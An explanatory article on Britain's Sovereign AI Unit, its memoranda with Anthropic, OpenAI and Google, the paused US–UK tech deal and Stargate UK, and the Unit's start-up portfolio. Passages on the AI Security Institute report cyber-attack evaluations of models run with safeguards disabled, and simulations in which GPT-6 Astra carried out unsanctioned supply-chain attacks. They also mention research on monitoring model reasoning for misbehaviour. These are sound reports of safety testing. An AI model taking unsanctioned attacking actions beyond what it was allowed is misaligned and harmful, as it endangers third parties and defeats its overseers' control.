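# The UK Sovereign AI Unit and Britain's deals with American AI companies

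## 2025: the Sovereign AI Unit and the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The Sovereign AI Unit is a British government body that invests in and supports British AI companies. The government founded it in 2025 and set aside up to £500 million for it. That same year, ministers signed memoranda on AI with three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both efforts grew out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, but their aims are in tension, since the Unit is meant to give Britain its own AI companies while the memoranda seek more benefit from American ones.

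Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI arm, founded in London) are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. Very few companies can do this, largely because of the cost of compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, developers used 10,000 times as much compute to train the frontier models of 2024 as they did for those of 2019.

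A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. It normally creates no legal duties, so if one side does nothing, the other has no claim against it. This makes a memorandum quick to sign and easy to announce, but its text alone is weak evidence that the parties will do what it describes.

### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Broadly, sovereign AI is a country's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on. People in the British debate use the phrase for at least four things, and a policy can deliver one of them without advancing the others.

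The most demanding sense of sovereignty is ownership, meaning that the important companies should be British. Even this is ambiguous. Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote the Action Plan, counted DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", although Google has owned it since 2014.

Others use "sovereign AI" to refer to where the computers are. In the UK government's November 2025 press release *AI to power national renewal*, the company AI Pathfinder presented £150 million of AI chips in Northamptonshire as a step towards sovereign AI, and its chief executive spoke of keeping sensitive data "firmly on British soil". But a computer in Northamptonshire can run a model that a company in San Francisco trained and can change at will. The term therefore has a third sense, which is control over how the models behave and what values they reflect.

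The last sense is assured access, which means Britain need not own or host anything so long as nobody can cut it off. On 13 June 2026, *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users* (Alencar, 2026) reported that Anthropic had pulled its newest model after the US government, citing national security, ordered a ban. Three days later, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials saw "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain.

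The official definition does not choose between these. The House of Commons science committee asked for a definition, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, replied by letter in December 2025 that sovereign capability means ensuring that the UK "has what it needs to become a global leader in AI" (Kendall, 2025). Almost any AI policy seems to fit that definition. The committee had also asked how much sovereign capability Britain currently had and how the government would measure it. Kendall listed spending programmes but gave neither an assessment nor a measure.

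### The recommendation and the Unit

Keir Starmer's government commissioned Clifford's plan within days of winning the July 2024 election. Most of its 50 recommendations concern infrastructure, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The last is to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI".

Clifford argued that by 2030 national security and prosperity might depend on having British companies at the frontier. He thought the existing labs were too far ahead for private investors alone to fund a challenger, at least for the next two or three years, so the state would have to be more active than British governments usually are. His models were Japan's industry ministry, MITI, and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s.

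He wanted the Unit to have money to invest in companies directly or form joint ventures with them. It could also find sites for their data centres, open up valuable public datasets, help them recruit abroad and introduce them to the national security agencies. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the economic gains and some influence over how frontier AI is governed.

The word "stake" is broad. Clifford suggested that the Unit might help to create new companies, back start-ups, or partner with companies "already at the frontier", most of which were American in January 2025. So from the beginning the Unit could fulfil its purpose either by taking a shareholding in a Cambridge start-up or by making a deal with a Californian lab.

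Ministers accepted the recommendation at once. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), published on 13 January, gave the new body a narrower-sounding task, "supporting national champions at the frontier of AI". But it offered help to "partnered companies", with no condition about nationality. A statement to the UK Parliament compared the planned team's agility to that of the Vaccines Task Force, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Neither document set a budget for the team.

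The budget for sovereign AI was public by July 2025, when the government put it at "up to £500 million". Officials later wrote "almost £500 million", and by April 2026 "£500 million". In 2025 the figure was a ceiling on future spending, and very little had been spent. In her December letter, Kendall named two projects, an £8 million investment in a drug-discovery consortium called OpenBind and support for a £5 million fellowship scheme.

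On 20 November 2025 the government named James Wise, a venture capitalist at the London firm Balderton Capital, as the Unit's chair. He said the fund would launch in 2026, aim to be the first choice for founders building essential parts of Britain's AI infrastructure and economy, and make "a meaningful return for the British taxpayer". ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reported that he would remain a partner at Balderton while chairing the fund.

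### Anthropic, February 2025

On 14 February 2025, nine months before Wise's appointment, the government used the Unit's name for quite different work. It announced an agreement with Anthropic, which it called "the work of the UK's new Sovereign AI unit", and said it would seek more agreements with leading AI companies. The same press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for serious risks, as the AI Security Institute.

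So the first achievement that the government credited to the Unit was a partnership with an American lab. One sentence in a press release is thin evidence about an institution, and the Unit was then a month-old idea with no chair. But the sentence fits the recommendation, and it fits what came next. In July the government wrote that the £500 million would go on backing national champions and also on "partnering with world leading companies like OpenAI". The emphasis on British founders came later. By April 2026, in the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, Sovereign AI had become a bet on "homegrown AI founders". The older role did not vanish from every description: the OECD_PLACEHOLDER

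The OECD's database entry *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (July 2026) still lists the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI among the Unit's key activities.

Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the short *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February, and the UK government published it a day later. It mainly concerns public services, with the two sides to explore how AI could improve the way people find government information and services online. Anthropic would also continue its research with the AI Security Institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and share findings from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models at work.

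The memorandum with Anthropic has one line on infrastructure, about securing the supply chain for advanced AI, with no site or amount of compute specified. The government's contribution is even vaguer, consisting of public services in which to try the technology and British research and data for Anthropic to build on. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", includes no sums of money, and leaves future purchasing decisions open, so it doesn't disadvantage Anthropic's rivals.

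### OpenAI, July 2025

Kyle signed the second memorandum with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 21 July. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is the only one of the three that contains the word "sovereign", which it uses in a fifth and much weaker sense. Sovereign AI here means ensuring that Britain keeps driving critical research and "participates actively in development of this unique technology". A country can participate without owning or controlling any of the technology.

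OpenAI's offer covers more ground than Anthropic's. The company would help find uses for its models across government and business, possibly in justice, defence and security, and education technology. It would consider taking part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has designated for faster data centre construction, and would work with the AI Security Institute, perhaps through a new programme for sharing technical information. The memorandum qualifies nearly every specific item with the word "may". In return, the government offers departments to work with and a possible place in the zones, which have better access to power and support with planning permission.

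The closing clause, like the one in Anthropic's memorandum, gives the agreement no legal force and no effect on later procurement. The text doesn't include any payment to OpenAI either, although the government said it would spend part of the £500 million on partnerships. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* concluded that ministers remained free to accept an offer from Anthropic as well, but the government already had a memorandum with Anthropic.

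### Google, July and December 2025

Google had two arrangements with the government. The earlier one, from July 2025, was with Google Cloud, the part of the company that sells computing and software to organisations. The legal form of this arrangement is unclear, and it should not be counted with the three memoranda. It is also separate from Google's £5 billion investment pledge of that year, which Fortune (2025) described as money for British AI infrastructure and research that would also help modernise government IT.

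The December agreement is a memorandum, and the most carefully drafted of them. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months. Kendall and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, signed it, but the legal party on the company's side is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Government publicity correctly called the partner "British-founded", but that description does not indicate who owns it now.

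Some of the offers are firmer than anything in the earlier texts. British scientists "will receive priority access" to DeepMind's scientific tools, including AlphaGenome, which is used to study DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. The AI Security Institute gets priority technical access to the company's frontier models. DeepMind will also try to develop a version of its Gemini model that follows England's national curriculum, and will explore a "Gemini for Government" product with Google Cloud. On infrastructure, the memorandum covers automated laboratories and research data but contains no plan for data centres.

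The government would help with the practical obstacles to opening such laboratories and work with DeepMind on which datasets to prepare for AI research. DeepMind also pledged to support the Technology Prosperity Deal, the US–UK agreement of that September.

The memorandum creates no financial commitments, and signing it "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in any competition for government work. It is also not legally binding, though UKTN (2025) wrote that it "commits" DeepMind to deliver scientific breakthroughs. The text contains no such commitment, and a company probably could not guarantee breakthroughs.

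### What had come of them by December 2026

Anthropic has the clearest public-service result. DSIT, the science and technology department that had signed the memorandum, selected the company to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant would start with job seekers, helping them find work and training and understand what support they could get. Anthropic called it "one of the first major outcomes" of the memorandum, and described a system that guides people through government processes as well as answering questions. The selection goes further than a statement of intent because a department chose a supplier for a particular product, but the announcement covers only building and piloting, and does not show that the assistant has helped anyone into a job.

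OpenAI's record in public services is harder to credit to its memorandum. The best example of the technology at work in the UK government's July 2025 press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, is Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort public responses to government consultations. Civil servants already had Consult before Altman signed the memorandum. The release also has plans for a larger London office "to follow", but the office had opened two years earlier and the memorandum makes no promise about its size. The largest later project, the Stargate UK data-centre plan of September 2025, was a separate agreement with its own troubles.

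Google's main physical promise was an automated laboratory, with robotics and Gemini built in, to look for new superconducting materials. The laboratory, the curriculum version of Gemini and the government product were all plans when the memorandum was published, and the announcements do not show that any of them is now in use. The AI Security Institute announced a second, research-only memorandum with the company in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. This agreement took effect straight away and covered shared data and joint publications. Its first topics included monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the effects of AI on the labour market.

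Delivery is easiest to see at the AI Security Institute, because it publishes results. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models had.

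The AI Security Institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to build a series of tougher simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

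The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Members of the public cannot switch off a commercial model's safeguards, so the institute very probably had OpenAI's cooperation. Money alone would not buy this kind of access, and Britain has it without owning a frontier lab.

It is unclear how much of this the memoranda produced, because the institute was testing frontier models before any of them were signed. Clifford's plan had already described it as the first safety institute to evaluate such models before release. The Anthropic memorandum refers to continuing a collaboration and the OpenAI memorandum to expanding one, and the institute had worked with DeepMind for two years before the December 2025 agreement. The memoranda may have deepened these relationships, and "priority" access may be useful just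 before a new model's release. But they give the institute no right to test anything, and a company could stop cooperating without breaching any legal obligation under them.

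## September 2025 to late 2026: the Technology Prosperity Deal and Stargate UK

Donald Trump and Keir Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology, and like the company memoranda, it is not binding. In the same week OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a plan to run its models on chips in Britain, and technology companies pledged to invest a combined £31 billion. The governments' deal contains no money, Stargate UK was a commercial plan, and most of the £31 billion was Microsoft's, though press reports often treat all three as one package.

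### The AI part of the deal

The AI section of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* is mostly about science. American and British research agencies intend to set up joint programmes that apply AI to biotechnology, precision medicine and fusion energy, with shared models and datasets and possibly joint funding. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for space missions. The two countries would also give researchers time on public AI computers, including Britain's AI Research Resource, through existing processes and with no promise of new machines.

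In the shorter commercial clauses, the governments intend to promote exports of American and British AI, offering "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. American companies can supply all of it, but there is no British-owned frontier lab to supply the models. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described the deal as the United States "exporting its world-class tech stack".

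Both sides also intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". The phrase usually means light regulation, but the memorandum does not define it or require Britain to change any law. The memorandum also does not mention Britain's digital services tax or online safety rules, which soon became the two governments' main technology disputes.

The last AI clause concerns the two countries' testing bodies, the AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They are to work towards best practice in measuring AI models and setting standards for them, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. In its announcement, the White House said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" this partnership, but did not explain the new focus.

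### The terms

The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. Either can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. These terms are normal for a memorandum. Unusually, this one "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate and wider trade agreement.

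Trump and Starmer had announced the general terms of that agreement, which was meant to settle trade issues including Trump's new tariffs, in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026). Chris Bryant, a British trade minister, later said in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) that Britain had secured a general tariff of 10%, no tariff on aerospace or pharmaceuticals, and a 10% tariff on cars within a quota. Much of the rest of the agreement was still under negotiation when the two leaders signed the technology deal.

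Tying one agreement to the other let the United States hold up cooperation on AI over a disagreement about food. The memorandum does not define "substantive progress" or appoint anyone to judge it. It requires a working group of ministers within six months and a formal review within twelve, but both deadlines run from the day the memorandum takes effect, so neither government can miss them if it never does.

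### The suspension

The condition mattered within three months, when British officials confirmed in mid-December 2025 that the United States had paused implementation. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025), citing the New York Times, attributed the pause to American frustration with Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food safety restrictions. The Financial Times put more weight on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*.

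Kratsios confirmed the link to trade in a post on 16 December, quoted in Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025). He cited Section III of the memorandum, which contains the condition, and said he hoped to resume work "once the UK has made substantial progress in implementing its commitments". The memorandum refers to progress on the trade agreement as a whole, which both governments have to carry out, but Kratsios mentioned only Britain's side of it.

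The two governments had made some progress. They had agreed a framework for pharmaceuticals earlier that month, and Peter Kyle, by then trade secretary, had just been to Washington for talks, but negotiations over steel had stalled. Nobody was there to rule on how much progress was enough, so the Trump administration could decide that this was too little. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported that officials suggested the pause was leverage to win concessions on food safety, agriculture and industrial goods.

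The Digital Services Tax was harder for Britain to give up because of the revenue it raises. TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* put this at around £800 million a year, more than the whole budget of the Sovereign AI Unit. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and £25 million from Britain, so it falls heavily on American firms such as Google and Amazon.

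The first Trump administration had threatened tariffs over the tax in 2020. Kirkwood (2026) recounted in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that Starmer's government nearly cut the tax in exchange for lower American tariffs, but eventually kept it. She thought the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law regulating harmful content on internet platforms, might be even more contentious for the Americans. In December 2025 British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away the tax or the digital rules.

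### A partial revival

For the next two months ministers avoided the word "suspended". In January the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked whether the United States had suspended the deal. He replied that the government looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). On 24 February a minister in the Lords referred to regular discussions about resuming work.

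A day later the Financial Times reported that work had tentatively restarted. According to Christy of Reuters, who could not immediately verify the report, senior officials had begun to discuss civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. The topics Christy listed did not include AI, and the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* described discussions on AI and quantum computing as still "on ice" after the restart.

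The working group of ministers was to be the deal's first institution. Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) records that an MP asked on 22 April what progress the government had made in setting it up. Narayan answered that the two governments were discussing "future governance and delivery timelines" for the joint initiatives. An MP asked again in May. More than seven months after the signing, the governments were apparently still discussing who would run the programme and when it would deliver.

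Meanwhile, parts of the trade agreement were moving forward. BritishAmerican Business' *UK US Economic Prosperity Deal One Year Progress Review* found that the beef and car quotas were in operation and that both sides had agreed the text on medicine prices. Steel and aluminium remained stalled, and there had been "little tangible movement" on non-tariff barriers, which include food standards. If the steps on beef, cars and medicines do not count as substantive progress, meeting the condition probably depends on whichever issues the United States still cares about.

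Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026, has taken a softer line on the tax. Kirkwood cited reports from August that Burnham's government was willing to "discuss" it with the Americans, although Politico reported that Britain would scrap the tax only once a global solution could replace it. Campaigners urged Burnham not to trade it away. Kirkwood wrote that by late October the deal's revival was still "partial" and efforts to agree on the tax and online safety had stalled. The United States had also renewed its threats, this time of 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

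The two countries announced new technology agreements in September 2026, but it is not obvious whether these count toward the Technology Prosperity Deal. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced two agreements to be signed at a London summit on 14 September. One was a supercomputing partnership between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which would use AI to speed up the development of fusion power. The other was a joint statement on regulating fusion. The department presented the summit as building on the two countries' "golden age" nuclear deal, and did not present the agreements as products of the Technology Prosperity Deal.

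The agreements fit the memorandum well in substance. It lists fusion among the subjects for joint AI research and calls for coordinated fusion research and harmonised regulation. Officials were also reportedly discussing fusion in February. So the agreements look like the easiest parts of the deal going ahead under another name, which suits both governments while the trade dispute continues.

The defence agreement looks separate from the memorandum. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported a partnership on AI and autonomous systems between a Ministry of Defence taskforce and the US defence department's AI office, partly to protect critical national infrastructure. The two countries' armed forces do not need a technology deal to work together. The memorandum names neither body and does not list military AI among its AI projects, though it refers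 in general terms to cooperation on critical infrastructure.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025 with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, and Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out the computers inside them. The announcement came two months after OpenAI's own memorandum with the British government, and the project never depended on the memorandum between the British and American governments.

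OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) described a plan in which Nscale would expand its planned capacity in Britain across several sites, Nvidia would provide access to its most advanced chips, and OpenAI would be the customer. The only site it named was Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, which was to be part of a new AI Growth Zone in the north-east of England.

OpenAI itself promised very little. It would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with "the potential to scale" to 31,000 over time. In energy and mining, an offtake agreement is a customer's commitment to buy what a project produces, which can help the developer borrow by showing lenders where revenue will come from. Exploring offtake did not commit OpenAI to buying anything, and the announcement gave no price or total investment. Later reports tended to drop the qualification. ITPro's *OpenAI hits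 the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, for example, described a plan "to initially deploy around 8,000 GPUs".

OpenAI called this "sovereign capacity" because its models would run on computers in Britain, for customers to whom jurisdiction matters, such as public services, banks, researchers and national security agencies. That has some value, since a hospital may not be able to send patient records abroad. But, as with the chips in Northamptonshire, location gives Britain no control over the models, and an American order like the one imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 could presumably have applied to a data centre in North Tyneside too.

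### The pause and the reasons for it

OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, just after the quarter in which it was to explore those first 8,000 GPUs. *OpenAI pauses UK data centre project over regulation, costs* (Muvija M and Sriram, 2026) quoted the company as saying that it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. OpenAI also pointed to its growing research hub in London and told ITPro that it was still delivering on its memorandum with the government.

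Energy prices are a believable reason, because electricity is one of the largest running costs of a data centre. The complaint about regulation is less clear. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* linked it to copyright. The government had planned to exempt AI training from copyright, but after a backlash from musicians and other artists, it adopted a holding position in late March that denied AI developers open access to copyrighted works. However, a data centre that only runs finished models can use ones trained outside Britain. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory argument "laughable" given the rules in the rest of Europe, and thought energy costs and overstretched global plans were more likely reasons.

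Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, thought OpenAI's stated concerns were "real enough" but unlikely to be its only reasons for the pause. He pointed to rising infrastructure costs and to the company's expected share listing, which gives it a reason to limit risky commitments. He also suggested that OpenAI might be using the pause to press ministers for clearer support.

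The best evidence for a wider cause comes from outside Britain. According to TelecomLive's *After UK exit, OpenAI scraps Norway expansion*, OpenAI also dropped plans to rent capacity directly from Nscale's data centre in Narvik, in northern Norway, and Microsoft took more of it instead. In March, OpenAI and its partner Oracle had reportedly abandoned an expansion in Texas amid concerns about financing. British copyright law and electricity prices cannot explain either decision, though they may have made Stargate UK easy to cut when OpenAI was pulling back from such commitments in several places.

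Britain also had less work under way to cut than Norway. Microsoft could take over capacity that Nscale was already building at Narvik. At Cobalt Park, Computer Weekly found about 35 megawatts of existing data centre capacity, but no construction or planning applications for more.

In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited the site before announcing the project (Stan 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). The finding came from a freedom of information response, which suggested that neither OpenAI nor Nscale had met the local authorities (AInauten, *OpenAI's apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment*). Nvidia seems to have visited in February 2026. A public body's records would not necessarily show a private visit, so the response does not prove that OpenAI never went. But it suggests that planning had not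 gone far, which is consistent with the absence of any planning application.

OpenAI has left open the possibility of returning, but there was no sign of this by late October, when Kirkwood wrote that investment pledges linked to the deal had "been abandoned".

### The £31 billion of pledges

The investment totals reported from Trump's visit are much larger than Stargate UK and easy to confuse with it. Muvija M and Sriram put inward investment across all industries at £150 billion. Technology companies' part of the announcements was £31 billion. Microsoft pledged £22 billion and Google £5 billion, which leaves about £4 billion for other companies, including Nvidia and the American cloud company CoreWeave. Headlines about a "£31B tech deal" wrongly attach that figure to the governments' memorandum.

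Ministers promoted a third figure, £30 billion, as the investment that the north-eastern growth zone could attract. According to AInauten's summary of the Guardian's findings, £10 billion was for a separate data centre backed by the American investment firm Blackstone, and the other £20 billion was an estimate of what the site would need, with no committed partners.

The company pledges were not part of the deal, so its suspension did not cancel them. According to the Washington Examiner, the BBC believed in December 2025 that the pledges were unaffected. Their most serious problem has been finding enough electricity.

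### Loughton and the grid

Nscale's other large British project, at Loughton in Essex, north-east of London, is separate from Stargate UK and was planned for Microsoft. Nscale pledged £2 billion to build the data centre, and Microsoft earmarked part of its £22 billion for a supercomputer there, which it expected to be the largest in the country. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, gave the planned size as 23,040 Nvidia GPUs by early 2027, with 50 megawatts of capacity at first and possibly 90 later. That is nearly three times as many chips as OpenAI had agreed to explore for the first stage of Stargate UK, and Microsoft, unlike OpenAI, had signed an agreement.

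The site was due to receive its electricity supply by the end of 2026. In late September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the site might not have enough power until the next decade. Microsoft then withdrew, and confirmed this on 19 October, according to AFP's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

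Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and told the BBC that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). Nscale and Microsoft are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, under agreements worth $44 billion that run until 2033, so Microsoft seems to have given up on the site but not on the company. This is awkward for Britain because one of its most prominent AI infrastructure companies is now building for its biggest customer abroad but not in the UK.

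Nscale could not get a grid connection at Loughton at any price that would have kept Microsoft in the project, and new grid capacity takes years to build. OpenAI, by contrast, complained about the price of energy, which the government could in principle subsidise.

The queue for grid connections causes part of the delay across the country. Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that contracted offers of new demand rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and that data centres accounted for at least 80 of those gigawatts. Developers can hold places for projects they may never build. In July 2026 Ofgem proposed charging large data centres between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept an offer. It would refund the money once the site has power and keep it if the developer drops out early. A 50-megawatt site, Loughton's initial size, would pay roughly £12 million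 to £36 million. The fee might remove speculative projects from the queue, but it would not by itself add capacity to London's grid.

There is little evidence that the other pledges are leading to construction. The clearest example is Google's data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire, but it opened in the same week as the pledge, so building work must have begun well before. Microsoft's pledge covers spending from 2025 to 2028, and only half of it is capital expenditure. Microsoft's departure from Loughton does not cancel the rest, but it removes the supercomputer, the pledge's most prominent project.

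## 2026: what the £500 million fund offers and what it has bought

The Sovereign AI Unit began work as an investment fund on 16 April 2026. It operates much like a venture capital firm, buying small stakes in young companies and hoping that a few will become very valuable. It can also offer things that private investors cannot, such as time on public supercomputers. By late November it had bought shares in at least seven companies and granted computing time to at least six others, but none of them trains general AI models on the scale of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

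### How the fund invests

The fund invests at market prices, alongside private investors. In Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), James Wise, the fund's chair, described his team as venture investors who back British AI companies "on commercial terms". Most investments were to be between £5 million and £10 million, usually in companies raising their first large sums.

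*From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the strategy Sovereign AI published in May, set a limit of £10 million per investment. The fund's home page still lists that limit, along with a minimum of £1 million. The fund also has delegated authority, which should let it agree deals without sending each one to ministers.

The fund aims for a "sovereign edge", meaning a few fields in which British companies could become indispensable to everyone else. It does not aim for self-sufficiency, which would mean a "sovereign wall" around every part of AI. Its priorities are efficient computing, new kinds of model, medicine, scientific discovery, AI safety and, since the autumn, robotics and industrial AI. The idea is presumably that other countries will hesitate to cut Britain off if they need something from it. But that only works if the government can influence what the British supplier does, and a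 small shareholding bought on market terms gives it little influence.

Only part of the £500 million is for buying shares. At the launch, the UK government also described an offer of £282 million in research and development support. This probably comes out of the same budget, which would leave about £218 million for everything else, enough for 21 investments at the ceiling.

### Compute, contracts and visas

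A start-up can receive up to one million free GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The chips are in Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Applicants need to show that they do substantial AI research in Britain and that they need the computing power.

In exchange for the compute, some recipients gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments, which normally lets the holder invest before the company makes the offer to anyone else. This right doesn't give the public any shares, so taxpayers benefit from a recipient's success only if the fund later buys a stake.

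Demand for the fund's compute has far exceeded supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that by June the fund had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours. The fund promised to double the compute available but did not give the total. In August the government counted 11 supported companies, five of them with equity investment. The other six had compute alone, the same number as at the launch. The application round has since closed.

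Help with government contracts came later, on 31 August, when the government opened the first competitions under a £100 million procurement scheme. Under the scheme, public bodies pay start-ups to develop AI for particular problems. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* listed four competitions, on NHS productivity, more efficient computing, AI for the armed forces, and the security of AI agents. Companies keep the intellectual property and can get some of the money upfront, which helps start-ups that lack the cash reserves public contracts often require. Sovereign AI offers awards and contracts of up to £10 million, so the scheme could pay for only ten at the maximum size.

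The fund also gives grants for datasets and automated laboratories that several companies could use. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that helps American exporters, advertises the grants as open to consortia that include non-British companies.

The visa offer is worth less money but may save a lot of time. Each company the fund invests in gets up to ten paid-for visas for research staff, with a decision within one working day. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) puts the saving at £3,000 to £14,000 per person, or at most £140,000 for ten. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a scheme that reimburses visa costs and is also open to some companies that receive only compute or a grant.

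### The portfolio

The table covers six of the fund's equity investments and the six companies that received compute at the launch. The fund had made at least one other equity investment by August.

| Company | Support | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Equity, April 2026 | Software that lets different kinds of chip work together |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Equity, May 2026 | New learning algorithms |
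| Isomorphic Labs | Equity, May 2026 | Drug design |
| OLIX | Equity, August 2026 | Chips for running AI models |
| Fractile | Equity, November 2026 | Chips for running AI models |
| Agon | Equity, November 2026 | Simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI |
| Prima Mente | Compute, April 2026 | Biological models for studying brain disease |
| Cosine | Compute, April 2026 | Coding agents for defence and regulated industries |
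| Cursive | Compute, April 2026 | Agents that learn from use |
| Doubleword | Compute, April 2026 | Software for running models on a customer's own systems |
| Twig Bio | Compute, April 2026 | Models for designing microbes used in manufacturing |
| Odyssey | Compute, April 2026 | Models that simulate the physical world |

The portfolio covers chips, the software that runs models on them, and specialised models and applications. Ineffable Intelligence and Cursive probably come closest to frontier research, since both are working on how AI systems learn. Cosine calls itself a "sovereign AI frontier lab", but its products are only for coding. Their main attraction is that a defence customer can run them without any outside connection, and so has real control over them. None of these companies offers a general model that could replace Claude or ChatGPT across the British economy.

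"British" is also a loose category here. Alphabet, Google's parent company, created Isomorphic Labs as a spin-off from DeepMind. Odyssey has operations in California, and Agon has a second office in Berlin. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) describes every supported company as "firmly anchored" in Britain, with its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or much of its staff there. A company apparently needs only one of these to qualify.

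The fund is also investing in companies that have already attracted a lot of private money. OLIX, which James Dacombe founded in 2024, raised $312 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion, according to UKTN's *UK chip firm OLIX valued at more than £2bn after major investment* (2026). The government did not announce its contribution, but at that valuation £10 million would have bought about 0.4% of the company.

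The same sum buys a larger share of a smaller company. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), so £10 million would have bought about 3% of the company. A second state investor, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, joined that round.

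### Fractile

Fractile, a company with offices in London and Bristol, designs chips for inference, the stage at which a trained model produces answers. It aims to make inference faster, cheaper and less energy-intensive. It has not yet sold a product and plans to ship its first chips in 2027.

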